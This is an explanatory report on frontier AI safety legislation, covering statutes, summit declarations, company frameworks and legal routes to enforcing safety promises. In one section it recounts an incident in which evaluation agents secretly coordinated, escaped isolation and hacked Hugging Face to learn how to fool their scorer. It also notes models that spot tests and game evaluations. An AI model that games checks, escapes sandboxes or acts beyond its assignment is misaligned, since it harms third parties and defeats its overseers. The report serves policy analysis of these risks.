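# Binding safety legislation for frontier AI

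## What frontier AI is and why laws for it are being debated

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of a given time. These models can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a contract, writing software or analysing an image, whereas earlier AI systems mostly did one job each. A handful of companies build them, and for several years those companies decided for themselves which dangers to test for and when a model was safe enough to release. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws on the subject. People disagree about whether such laws do any good and how much further they should go.

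### Training, testing and release

A frontier model is a neural network, made of many simple, connected calculating units. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly one unit acts on the next. Developers do not write that behaviour line by line, but use a process called training to find the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments requested at a summit in 2023, describes two main stages. In pre-training, the developer runs huge amounts of text, images and other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then makes the raw model usable, partly by rewarding outputs that people or automatic checks score well. Building a leading system from scratch costs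 hundreds of millions of dollars, which largely explains why so few firms try. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States; Alibaba and DeepSeek in China build models of the same general kind.

A law regulating frontier models has to define which models it covers. Statutes usually do this by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) performed during training, not the number per second. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) perform about 1.7 × 10^26 operations. Training compute is convenient for lawmakers because developers can estimate it before training starts, but it is an imperfect measure of ability. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. The latter adds nothing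 to the training total. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), written for the World Internet Conference, defines the frontier by what models can do and sets no numerical threshold. That definition fits the idea of frontier AI better but is much harder to write into a statute.

Developers evaluate a model during and after training by giving it tasks, some of them dangerous by design, to find out what it can do. Governments have begun to do this too. Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems. But according to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish a test from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

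Developers release models in two main ways. Most keep the weights on their own computers and let customers use the model through a website or a programming interface, so they can still change or withdraw it. Others publish the weights. Anyone can then run or alter such an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and outsiders usually know little about that period. A legal duty that begins at release does not cover anything that happens earlier.

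### Two meanings of "high-risk"

People use the phrase "high-risk AI" for two largely unrelated things, which causes a lot of confusion. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, a high-risk system is mainly one used for a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, policing or border control. The system's size doesn't matter, so a small program that ranks job applications can be high-risk in this sense even though it could never help anyone build a weapon.

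The other sense, which is the one frontier safety legislation addresses, concerns a model so capable that it might cause severe harm whatever its owner meant it for. The Act deals with such models separately, and defines "systemic risk" as large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. (Bengio and colleagues use the term for the effects of widespread AI use on jobs and human autonomy.) The two categories can overlap, as when an employer uses a frontier model to sift applicants, but the arguments for regulating one do not carry over to the other. Proof that hiring software treats some applicants unfairly is a reason to regulate hiring software, but it has almost no bearing on whether a developer should have to test whether a model can help with bioweapons before releasing it.

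### The harms that legislators have in mind

Most lists of frontier AI risks start with weapons of mass destruction. A model could give an amateur knowledge that used to require years of specialist training. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Those results do not show that the models would provide such help. It also remains hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting materials still stops people. Statutes and company policies commonly name nuclear weapons too, though the *International AI Safety Report* has a chapter on biological and chemical risks and none on nuclear ones.

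The evidence is much firmer for cyberattacks. Criminals and state-backed groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio points to attacks in late 2025 in which a group, allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Models' cyber abilities are also growing fast. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two models tested later exceeded that trend. By August, OpenAI had determined that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the level of cyber capability the company classes as critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

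The third fear, and the most disputed, is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Qiao and colleagues place it among risks whose triggers are still poorly understood, and Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities. Their evidence ended in December 2025, seven months before a group of AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI.

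### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

An AI agent is a model equipped with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so it can carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI was running large numbers of agents through ExploitGym, an evaluation of their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The company had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without access to the open internet, but many found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

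Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the best independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents took part in the unsanctioned exchange and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

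No person told the agents to break into Hugging Face's systems. Many of them had been given tasks that could not be solved. They had already worked out how to produce passing answers by cheating, but their reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to detect it. They broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, though it did not actually check for cheating. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway, while others declined, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

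OpenAI did not notice the intrusion at the time. Hugging Face detected it and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an internal alert on 19 July, evidence on 20 July that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and a public admission on 21 July.

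METR's investigators studied the agents' conduct but not the extent of the damage, so information about the damage comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained "limited private data" and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. According to its later, fuller reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, all apparently connected with the evaluation. The damage was modest, but a human intruder with the same access could have done far worse, as presumably could agents with a worse goal.

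The investigation has limits that affect how far it can be relied on. OpenAI defined its scope and could redact non-public information, although the investigators say that no redaction was important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They had to use AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. They took no payment, but they acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid deterring other companies from inviting outsiders in.

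Later, in September, Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that OpenAI had found 53 cases of its agents posting images from ChatGPT users to outside websites, and had notified dozens of third parties whose websites or services its agents might have affected. OpenAI still called the Hugging Face attack the most severe incident of the kind.

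Both sides of the argument over legislation can use this incident. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and concedes that one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet as early as late May. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in place by late August, improved with hindsight from its investigation, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Before the incident, it already used earlier monitors of this kind on many of its training runs, but not on these tests. Supporters of binding rules will say that legal duties exist to prevent such omissions. Opponents can reply that OpenAI published a technical report, let in outside investigators and paused part of its training, apparently without a regulator's order. Neither argument settles much by itself, because one incident at one company cannot show how developers behave in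 general.

### The question before legislatures

The debate is over whether legislatures should impose safety duties, enforceable by a court or public authority, on the developers of frontier models, or leave safety to the developers' promises, existing law and the market. These duties range from publishing a safety policy to obeying an order to stop training a model, and someone may well favour the first and oppose the last.

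Voluntary commitments, existing law and market pressure are real alternatives to new law. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, setting out how they plan to handle severe risks, and Bengio and colleagues describe most risk management in the industry as voluntary. Existing law also offers some recourse. In a post on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute against hacking. One difficulty is that the Act punishes intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended any. California instead brought a civil suit against the company in November 2026. Customers can abandon a careless developer, but a harmed bystander, as Hugging Face was, has no purchases to withhold.

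Governments also face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" about when to act: acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Pressure to act has grown since July, including from inside the industry. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, as saying that in 2027 governments will need to define the safe frontier "in law". It also describes new bills in California and a draft federal act that would override state laws on model development for three years.

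The main events so far:

- **November 2023:** AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park; Bletchley Declaration
- **May 2024:** Seoul summit; Frontier AI Safety Commitments
- **August 2024:** EU AI Act enters into force
- **September 2024:** California's governor vetoes SB 1047
- **January 2025:** First *International AI Safety Report*
- **February 2025:** Paris summit
- **August 2025:** EU duties for general-purpose models begin to apply
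- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53
- **December 2025:** New York enacts the RAISE Act
- **February 2026:** Second *International AI Safety Report*; AI Impact Summit in India
- **July 2026:** OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face
- **August 2026:** OpenAI and METR publish their reports on the incident
- **November 2026:** California sues OpenAI
- **December 2026:** California legislators introduce the ASSURE Act and the Keeping Human Control of AI Act

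## What makes a safety commitment binding

People in this debate use the word "binding" loosely. When the heads of several AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, President Trump called it "morally binding", while House Speaker Mike Johnson called its commitments voluntary (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). Both can be correct, because a promise can be morally binding without creating a legal duty.

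### Obligation, precision and delegation

International lawyers have long had this problem with treaties and declarations. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, dealt with it by splitting the idea into three parts:

- **Obligation:** the rule binds the actor legally, so that others can judge its conduct under the general rules and procedures of law. Moral duty alone is not enough, and neither is coercion.
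- **Precision:** the text defines unambiguously what it requires, allows or forbids.
- **Delegation:** a third party, such as a court or agency, has authority to interpret and apply the rule, and sometimes to make further rules.

Each part is a matter of degree and can vary independently. A statute that caps emissions of a pollutant scores high on all three because it binds everyone in the country, sets a numerical limit, and leaves courts and an agency to apply it. A duty to report stolen model weights to a state agency within 72 hours would be the same kind of rule.

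Abbott and colleagues give obligation the most weight, then delegation, then precision. They wrote about relations between states, where courts are few and often weak. For companies inside one country, a reasonable minimum is a legal duty that a court or public authority can enforce. The more precise that duty is, the more it settles in advance what a company must do.

The definition deliberately leaves out how strict a rule is and whether anyone obeys it. A declaration with no legal force can have the same content as a statute. A binding AI law might require very little of a company, such as publishing a policy of its own choosing, while a voluntary policy might require a great deal, so the fact that a rule is binding does not show that it makes anyone safer.

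### Binding but vague, precise but unenforceable

The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer bound the states that joined it, but most of its commitments were general exhortations and no independent body applied them. Governments added precise rules two years later in the Montreal Protocol. An AI statute would have the convention's weakness if it required "appropriate" precautions against severe harm but gave nobody authority to decide what was appropriate, because developers would then interpret the duty themselves.

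Vague wording is much less of a problem when there is a strong court or regulator. "Do not drive recklessly" is vaguer than a speed limit, yet courts apply it routinely. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and judges have worked out what that means case by case. This approach is attractive for frontier AI because legislators can't know which tests will matter in two years, but a developer may learn whether it complied only after it has acted.

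Precise rules also have drawbacks. Abbott and colleagues point out that a driver who normally does 50 miles an hour may slow down if told to "drive slowly", but not if told the limit is 55. Detailed wording can also leave an enforcing body less room for judgement, which is why *The Concept of International Delegation* treats high precision as a possible sign of low delegation.

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise but had no legal force. Its signatories made this clear by specifying that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty. Company safety frameworks can also be precise without being legally binding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate provisions on the timing of risk reports, on redactions and on how the company selects outside reviewers. By itself, the policy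 creates no legal duty, and Anthropic can rewrite it. The first version dates from September 2023, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies such unilateral revision as a general weakness of AI laboratories' voluntary commitments.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the three parts to five texts that people describe as binding or voluntary without much agreement.

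| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declaration (Bletchley, 2023) | None | Low | None | No. It may influence later law, but nobody can sue over a breach. |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Moral only | Low | Auditors, without legal powers | No. A company that ignores it breaks its word but not the law. |
| Voluntary code that counts towards compliance with a statute (EU code of practice) | In the AI Act, not in the code | Higher in the code than in the Act | European Commission | The code is not, but the duties behind it are. A developer that stays out must show compliance in another way. |
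| Statute that makes a company follow its own policy (California's SB 53) | Yes | Largely up to the company | State attorney general | Yes, although the company writes much of the rule. |
| Statute with fines suspended for a grace period (South Korea's AI act) | Yes | Varies by duty | A ministry that does not yet impose fines | Yes. The duty exists already, but breaking it costs little for now. |

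The White House accord provides for outside auditors, but they would report to company boards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. This is not delegation, because a company's board is part of the company that made the promise. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That board would add delegation only if it had authority to act when a company refused to cooperate.

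SB 53 is the most awkward of the five because it turns a company's promise into a legal duty, yet lets a cautious company reduce its exposure by promising less. Enforcement is also weaker than the attorney general's formal powers suggest. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

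### Law against deceptive statements

A voluntary promise can also acquire legal force without a new statute, because general law already penalises some kinds of false statement. Consumer protection law is the most direct route. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made safety pledges at the White House, and critics immediately called for something enforceable. Four days after the announcement, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could already enforce the pledges.

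Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the agency must prove a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" roughly means that the representation, omission or practice would affect what the consumer does. The agency doesn't have to show a bad motive. Stanford Law School notes that motive is also irrelevant under a policy the FTC proposed in July 2026 on companies that covertly steer their AI systems' answers.

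There is a good precedent for enforcing voluntary pledges. The FTC brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. The 2023 safety pledges are harder to litigate because they relied on words such as "developing" and "prioritizing", and it is difficult to prove that a company failed to prioritise something. The FTC judges the overall impression a statement leaves, so loose wording is not a complete defence. But most of its privacy cases ended in settlements, which leaves few court rulings to rely on.

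Materiality is another obstacle. Someone may subscribe to ChatGPT because it writes well, without having read anything about how OpenAI isolates its experiments. And the harm to Hugging Face in July did not come from misleading a customer.

Private citizens cannot sue under the FTC Act, so enforcement depends heavily on the agency's priorities. The FTC (2025) listed requiring companies to substantiate claims about AI safety as part of its AI work. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* describes how the agency later cancelled its own order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool. That reversal is only indirect evidence of how the FTC would treat safety promises, because the agency objected to penalising a tool that someone might misuse, and it still pursues false claims about AI products.

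States have very similar powers, and two have used theirs against OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General sued in June 2026, alleging among other things that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. California's November suit is more closely related to frontier safety. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies. In a reply quoted by Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. The company also says it has strengthened its safeguards since July.

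California still has to prove its allegations, which may be difficult. According to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with a little public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and would not describe in detail all the incidents it knew of. The attorney general also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If this account is right, even a claimant with subpoena power struggles to learn whether a company kept its word. A law requiring regular incident reports would give the state some of those facts before it had to sue.

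A deeper weakness is that a company can avoid liability for deception by making no promises, however dangerous its conduct. California has partly addressed this by adding a public nuisance claim, which concerns the danger OpenAI allegedly created, regardless of what the company told people about it.

### Government contracts

A government agency that buys AI services can write a safety promise into the contract, then terminate the contract or claim damages if the company breaks the promise. The agency must prove that the term applied, that the company breached it and, for damages, that the breach caused a loss. In the United States, the False Claims Act adds a stronger remedy against contractors that lie to get paid. The government must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false claim, and that the falsehood mattered to the decision to pay. Damages are triple the loss, and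 a whistleblower can bring the case on the government's behalf. The claim is much weaker if officials kept paying after learning of the breach.

Government contracts can make vague promises precise by specifying tests, deadlines and access for inspectors. But they bind only companies that want the government's business. They also usually cover only the product the government buys, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models inside OpenAI. The public has no say if an agency waives a safety term it finds inconvenient.

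Not every agreement with a government binds a company the way a purchase contract does. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before release, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. An executive order in June 2026 created a broader early-access programme, which is also voluntary. Agreeing to let officials test a model does not commit a company to withhold it if they find something alarming.

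Officials can still make a voluntary programme hard to refuse. The June order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing, yet ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Center for American Progress reads this as a message to developers about how voluntary the programme really was. The export controls were legally binding, but they did not legally require developers to take part in testing. Under the three-part definition, this kind of pressure is coercion, which may change what companies do but gives them no stated rule to comply with.

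### Securities disclosure

Companies that raise money from investors are liable for misleading them, including about safety. Under the main American anti-fraud rule, investors must prove that the company made a false or misleading statement about something material, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused their loss. If the false statement is in the formal documents for a public share offering, investors need not prove that the company intended to deceive.

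A safety statement can support a legal claim when a technical standard defines its terms, as a case about driverless cars shows. In October 2023 a vehicle run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court let key claims proceed. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) explains that the court distinguished two phrases Cruise had used interchangeably. "Level 4" autonomy could support a claim because an engineering standard defines it, while "fully driverless" could not, because reasonable investors would take it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. The court also compared Cruise's public account of the accident, which left out the dragging, with what the company had to tell regulators.

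Most statements about AI safety are general assurances, which courts often dismiss as "puffery", meaning talk too vague for anyone to rely on. Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI’s Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025) describes the line between puffery and material falsehood as central to AI securities cases. A claim based on "We take safety seriously" would probably fail, while one based on a statement that outside testers examined every model before release might succeed if the statement were false.

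Even a successful claim compensates shareholders, not the people a model has harmed. A company can also protect itself by disclosing the danger and carrying on. Anthropic's share prospectus warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Investors who read that warning would find it hard to argue later that the company hid the risk. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the same document as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators but will not slow development unless the whole industry does. If Anthropic did that, shareholders would have little basis for complaint.

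Liability for inaccurate promises also gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones. Pao and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Cooley, advise companies to check statements to investors for words like "all" and "every", and to prefer plain language that a court is less likely to measure against a technical definition. This is sensible advice for any one company, but if every developer follows it, fewer promises will be precise enough to enforce. Mandatory reports counter this because companies cannot choose to leave the details out. In the Cruise case, the reports to regulators gave the court something definite to compare with the company's public story.

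## What governments and companies promised, from Bletchley in 2023 to 2026

The best-known safety promises about frontier AI are in a handful of short texts, and how far consumer or securities law applies to them depends on their wording. Governments negotiated some of the texts at a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England. Companies signed others, in one case alongside the American president. None of the texts creates a legal duty, and their commitments differ widely.

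### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. A week before it opened, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the country would not rush to regulate a technology that nobody yet fully understood, so the summit's Bletchley Declaration was unlikely to contain rules. Its main achievement was the list of signatories. On the first day, the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries and the European Union had agreed to it, among them the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia.

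The signatories saw the most serious dangers in "frontier" AI, which included the most capable general-purpose models and narrower systems with harmful abilities. They worried about deliberate misuse and about models acting against human intentions. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI's capacity to amplify disinformation, and they accepted that "serious, even catastrophic, harm" was possible. They also mentioned bias, privacy and deceptive content, but in much less detail.

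The signatories' agenda had two parts. First, governments would identify the risks they shared and build a common scientific understanding of them. Second, each country would develop its own policies to deal with those risks, cooperating where appropriate. Any legislation would belong to the second part, and the signatories left it entirely to each country. They recognised that approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and they favoured proportionate, innovation-friendly regulation. A country could therefore claim to be following the declaration whether it had a strict licensing law or no AI law at all.

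No company signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*. In it, governments affirmed that frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, including through testing and evaluation. They went no further than encouraging developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce harmful capabilities.

The other results of the summit had more practical effect. On the second day, several leading developers and a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed on a statement about safety testing. Governments and companies would work together to test the next generation of models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, safety and society. The statement gave governments a role in ensuring that outsiders tested models, but it set no date for handing over a model, no minimum period of access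 and no procedure for responding to a bad result. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reports that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to testing before deployment, but that three of them had reportedly not yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute pre-deployment access by late April 2024.

British officials had also pressed developers to publish their safety policies in the weeks before the summit, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. They asked about nine areas of practice, including the security of model weights and "responsible capability scaling", which means deciding in advance what extra precautions a more capable model will need. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published answers. Each company described its practices in its own terms, so the answers were hard to compare,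 but they established that outsiders could reasonably expect to see such a document.

The last result was the commission for a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. It assesses evidence and leaves policy to governments. It is the most direct product of the first part of the Bletchley agenda, and it has continued after the summits stopped focusing on safety.

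### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

Six months later Britain and South Korea hosted a second summit, which produced the most specific promises of the series. Sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included the leading American developers, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu AI from China, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Four more, including Nvidia, had joined by February 2025.

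The central promise was that each company would publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. The companies also endorsed a list of existing good practices, such as having people inside and outside the company attack a model to find its weaknesses (known as red-teaming) and protecting unreleased weights from theft. Eight numbered clauses then set out what a company must do. In paraphrase, it promises to:

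1. Assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should consider how well the safeguards work and, again as appropriate, what outside evaluators found.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. It should explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples, and monitor how close a model is to crossing one.
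3. Explain how it will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds.
4. Set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. It may go on developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Keep investing in its ability to do all of the above.
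6. Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources inside the company to carry out the first five clauses.
7. Make its implementation public, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. It should share what it holds back with trusted bodies, such as its home government, as appropriate.
8. Explain what part outsiders play, "if at all", in assessing its models and its framework.

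Clause 4 is the nearest thing to a stop rule in any of these texts. Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for a model to give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. It tests a new model and finds that it does. It then adds a filter to block the dangerous answers and tests whether people can get round it. The company can release the model if the filter holds, but it has promised to stop if the filter fails and nothing else works.

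The weakness is that the company itself chooses the threshold, designs the test and decides whether the filter is good enough. The second clause calls for input from "trusted actors", which may include the home government, but nobody outside the company has to agree with the outcome. The signatories also kept the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. A company whose next model was about to cross a threshold could move the threshold, publish its reasons and arguably still keep its commitment.

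The commitments still have some substance. Readers can check whether a framework exists and whether it contains thresholds. The stop rule covers development as well as deployment, so as written it applies to a model that never leaves the company. Experimental models of that kind did the damage at Hugging Face two years later.

Governments also made promises at Seoul. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration, published by the Australian government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which builds on the Bletchley testing statement. A larger group of 27 countries went further and agreed to develop shared thresholds, including for the point at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards, according to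 the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Examples included helping to make biological or chemical weapons and escaping human oversight. China did not sign, although Zhipu had joined the companies' commitments.

The companies had agreed that their own thresholds should align with international agreements their governments had joined, so shared thresholds would have addressed much of the weakness in the companies' text. But the ministers at Seoul promised only to work on proposals, and the next summit produced no common thresholds.

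### Paris and New Delhi

France called its meeting of February 2025 the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety" from the title. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Its priorities were wider access to AI, innovation without market concentration, the future of work, energy use and international cooperation. It listed safety among the qualities AI should have. The signatories praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but added none for frontier developers.

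The United States and Britain both refused to sign the statement, for different reasons. The British government said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain objected partly because the text had too little in it, so the two refusals were not a joint rejection of safety rules.

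The declaration from India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, had the support of 86 countries and two international organisations when the organisers published it. The United States, Britain and China all signed, and no leading AI power publicly refused. The signatories called for secure and trustworthy AI, but most of the text concerned access to computing power, economic growth, skills and the use of AI in science. Its initiatives were voluntary, so the United States could sign even though Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, said at the summit that the country totally rejected global governance of AI.

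AI companies made two promises of their own at New Delhi. They said they would share anonymised information about how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs, and improve the evaluation of models in more languages and cultural settings. Both are useful, and the second could help with safety because safeguards often work less well in languages that developers test less. But neither promise covers what a company should do with a model that turns out to be dangerous.

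### The White House accord, September 2026

Alarm over the Hugging Face incident led to the next important text, an accord that came largely from the industry. Stan's *‘This is a start’* (2026) relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, devised the accord and circulated the draft. The idea arose in a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president, about a week before the signing. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, gathered support, and administration officials helped with the wording.

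President Trump signed it on 29 September with the leaders of six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder were at the same lunch, but neither company signed.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, goes through the four steps. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI.) A company that trains and deploys frontier models should:

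1. Run internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning roughly whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and deployment. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. Have an internal team check that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
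3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee the work, receive the reports of both kinds of auditor, and see that problems are fixed.

The clause on hacking is new and clearly a response to incidents at AI companies. By then, Mascellino notes, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents of their own.

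The arrangement closely resembles the way American public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors. In accounting, however, a statute requires these checks and a regulator inspects the auditors, while the accord has neither a statute nor a regulator behind it. None of the four steps requires a company to publish its findings, set a risk threshold or hold back a model, and the signatories attached no penalty for ignoring them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked on.

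*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the signatories as writing, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." They committed to the steps whether or not that happens, though the report notes that the companies were already taking some of them or had previously promised to. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, viewed the accord more favorably, as a balance between regulation and the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety.

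At first the accord had no timetable. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on one, which Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) sets out. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. Outsiders will be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor. But the timetable sets no date for finishing the audit, and the standards are internal, so a company could meet every deadline with weak standards and an audit that had barely started.

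The accord also gives the government no role in testing models. That falls under a separate framework for pre-release testing, which the government drew up over the summer and has not published. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes a reported 30-day review, during which a company would keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. Smaller developers complained that they could not tell whether or how the framework applied to them.

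### The Paris Call and the UN appeal, November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron of France tried to involve governments again. After talks in October with about 50 participants, including heads of government and AI companies, he named three priorities: independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers (Open Magazine, *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, 2026).

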